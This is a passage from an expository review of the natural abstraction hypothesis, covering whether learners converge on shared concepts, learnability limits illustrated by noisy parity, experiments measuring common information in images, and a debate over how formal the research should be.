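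The number of candidate latents might well be large. The features that any group of dogs share are a candidate latent, and any combination of features can define a group, such as grey dogs with three legs. If a definition can require, forbid or ignore each of only 20 yes-or-no features, there are 3²⁰ combinations, or about 3.5 billion. A theory of convergence has to explain why minds learn "dog" and skip nearly all the other candidates.

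Wentworth compares the process to clustering, in which an algorithm sorts data points into groups, recalculates what is typical of each group, and repeats until nothing changes. If the data have gaps in them, different starting guesses usually lead to one of a few results. But if the points lie evenly around a circle and the algorithm must form two groups, every diameter gives an equally good division, so the solutions form a continuum. Whether a set of concepts is discrete therefore depends on the data.

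A theorem in machine learning gives a reason to doubt that different learners will find the same concepts. Researchers have long trained networks to try to discover the independent factors behind a set of images, such as an object's shape and colour. Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2023), in *Gács-Körner Common Information Variational Autoencoder*, cite the theorem, which says that a learner cannot identify these factors from the data alone without some built-in preference. For example, if two factors are independent and normally distributed with equal variances, so are their sum and difference, and either pair fits the images equally well. Colour can likewise be split into red, green and blue components or, equally well, into hue, saturation and brightness. Agreement on individual concepts would therefore have to come partly from preferences that the learners share, or from richer data,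 such as images in which only some of the factors change.

### Could a learner find them?

A reviewer of Chan and colleagues' post argued that the programme needs learning theory, which studies how many examples and how much computation a learner needs. The claim that all minds learn the same abstractions is partly about learning, and the reviewer wanted to know which abstractions minds can learn at all.

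Wentworth and Lorell come closest to a reply with two informal arguments, one from minimality and one from maximality, which favour natural latents in systems with narrow channels or unreliable inputs. Both arguments count the bits needed to store the latent but not the work of finding it, which can be enormous.

Suppose each of two observables consists of 25 strings of 1,000 random-looking bits. A fair coin R decides whether the number of 1s at certain secret positions is even or odd. The positions are the same in every string, and each string independently has the wrong parity 5% of the time. Given R, the observables are independent. Anyone who knows the positions can recover R from either observable by taking the majority parity of its 25 strings, leaving only about a billionth of a bit of uncertainty. R is therefore an almost perfect natural latent of just one bit.

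A learner without the list must solve learning parity with noise. A few thousand strings contain enough information to identify the positions. If the data had no errors, the learner could solve a set of linear equations, but the chance that 1,000 strings all have no errors is about 5 × 10⁻²³. Cleverer methods exist, but none is known to be efficient as the strings grow longer, and some cryptographic schemes depend on the problem's difficulty. A learner with limited time would see only noise, even though both of Wentworth and Lorell's arguments favour R.

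The example is contrived, and nothing in a gear or a gas resembles it. A gear's speed is an average, which is about the easiest kind of function to learn. But the programme relies on a separate hypothesis, which it doesn't state mathematically, that the world's natural latents are easy to compute and to find. Wentworth comes close to stating it when he says that a capable mind could in principle do without natural abstractions, for example by simulating everything at the quantum level, but only with exponentially more computation or data. He expects nearly all capable systems to use natural abstractions instead. Shannon's quantities cannot express this argument, since both approaches may use the same information.

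A system's goals also affect which concepts are useful to it. Suppose one player of a computer game scores points for bright pixels in the top half of the screen, and another for bright pixels around the rim. "Top half" is useful to one player and "rim" to the other, though both see the same screen. One defender of the hypothesis pointed out that if they play on the same board, each has to predict the other's moves and so needs both concepts. Their concepts then converge because each player's goals are part of the other's environment, which would not be true of players who never meet.

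### What have experiments measured?

Chan and colleagues worried in their review that no major test of the hypothesis had happened almost two years after Wentworth announced a project to test it. In April, September and December 2021, Wentworth had sounded hopeful about running experiments soon. The programme's own experiments have been small. They include work with the Game of Life (a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules), an image-generating network, and networks trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Wentworth described the MNIST work, from the summer of 2022, as relatively simple checks. These checks concerned information at a distance, so they do not bear directly on redundancy or natural latents.

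He defended the delay by saying he already had a lot of evidence for a rough version of the hypothesis. For the details he had not worked out, it was hard to tell whether an experiment measured the right thing. Chan and colleagues thought that researchers who study the insides of neural networks were already making progress on universality without the theory.

By 2025, Wentworth and Lorell regarded convergence as the default outcome, at least to a large extent. They cited how quickly babies learn words, the many human-readable features that researchers find inside networks, the success of merging separately trained networks, and a study by Minyoung Huh and colleagues (2024), who argue that networks are converging on a common representation of reality. These observations support convergence among existing systems. But the networks learn from photographs, text and code that humans made at human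 scales, and many of them share design features. Similar training data and design would produce the same pattern even if redundancy in the world contributed little.

Kleinman and colleagues come closer to the quantities in the theorems by training a network to estimate Gács–Körner common information from pairs of images. An encoder turns each image into a common part and a private part. The training enforces redundancy by penalising any difference between the two common parts. It also penalises information in the private parts more heavily than information in the common part, so that whatever the images share ends up in the common part. In one test, the two images in each pair showed the same object from the same angle, but the colours of the floor, wall and object varied independently. The table shows how much usable information each part of the network held about each feature.

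| Feature | Same in both pictures? | Entropy (bits) | In the common part (bits) | In the private part (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Yes | 3.00 | 2.73 | 0.19 |
| Shape | Yes | 2.00 | 1.98 | 0.37 |
| Viewing angle | Yes | 3.91 | 3.83 | 0.19 |
| Each of the three colours | No | 3.32 | About 0 | 3.31 |

The common part held 8.54 of the 8.91 bits that the pictures shared and no information about the colours. So experimenters can measure redundancy in images, at least when they know the answer in advance. Kleinman and colleagues prove that an ideal version of the method separates common information from private information, but it need not separate size from shape within the common part, so the problem of blends returns in practice. They also built the network to find redundant information, so its success does not show that a network trained for another purpose would do the same.

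A direct test would train several different learners on unrelated tasks in the same environment. It would then estimate how much of the dependence between parts of the environment each learner's internal variables leave unexplained, how well those variables can be recovered from each part separately, and how easily one learner's variables predict another's. Usable information suits the last measurement because Xu and colleagues proved that it can be estimated reliably from samples if V is not too complex, with an error that typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples. Mutual information, by contrast, is very hard to estimate for data as large as images. Kirchner's 2026 comparison of features in small language models used a related score from condensation, but no published experiment appears to have measured mediation and redundancy across independently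 trained learners.

### How formal should the work be?

Chan and colleagues also objected to Wentworth's reliance on examples and proof sketches, which they thought fine for introducing an idea but not for building on it. Readers could easily mistake an intuition for a theorem. Wentworth answered that one should add formality only when it is the right formality. He had expected to replace his infinite limits with finite approximations and did not yet know the best way to handle them, so he wrote proofs only in as much detail as he expected to survive the change. He also thought that academic incentives favor making work easy to defend over finding the truth quickly.

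Jenner agreed about the incentives, and admitted he had added material to his own papers only to make them defensible. But he thought more precision would also lead to true results faster. He warned of the opposite failure, in which people think constantly about important problems but never produce a result anyone can use. The review also expressed doubt that Wentworth could leave the formal work to others. The telephone theorem and the generalized Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem had been public for about a year and a half before the review provided full proofs.

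Later events partly support both sides. Wentworth and Lorell's intuition that a stochastic natural latent implies a deterministic one held up, although their proof was flawed. But when the proof that abstractions have a maximum-entropy form failed, Wentworth came to doubt the claim too.
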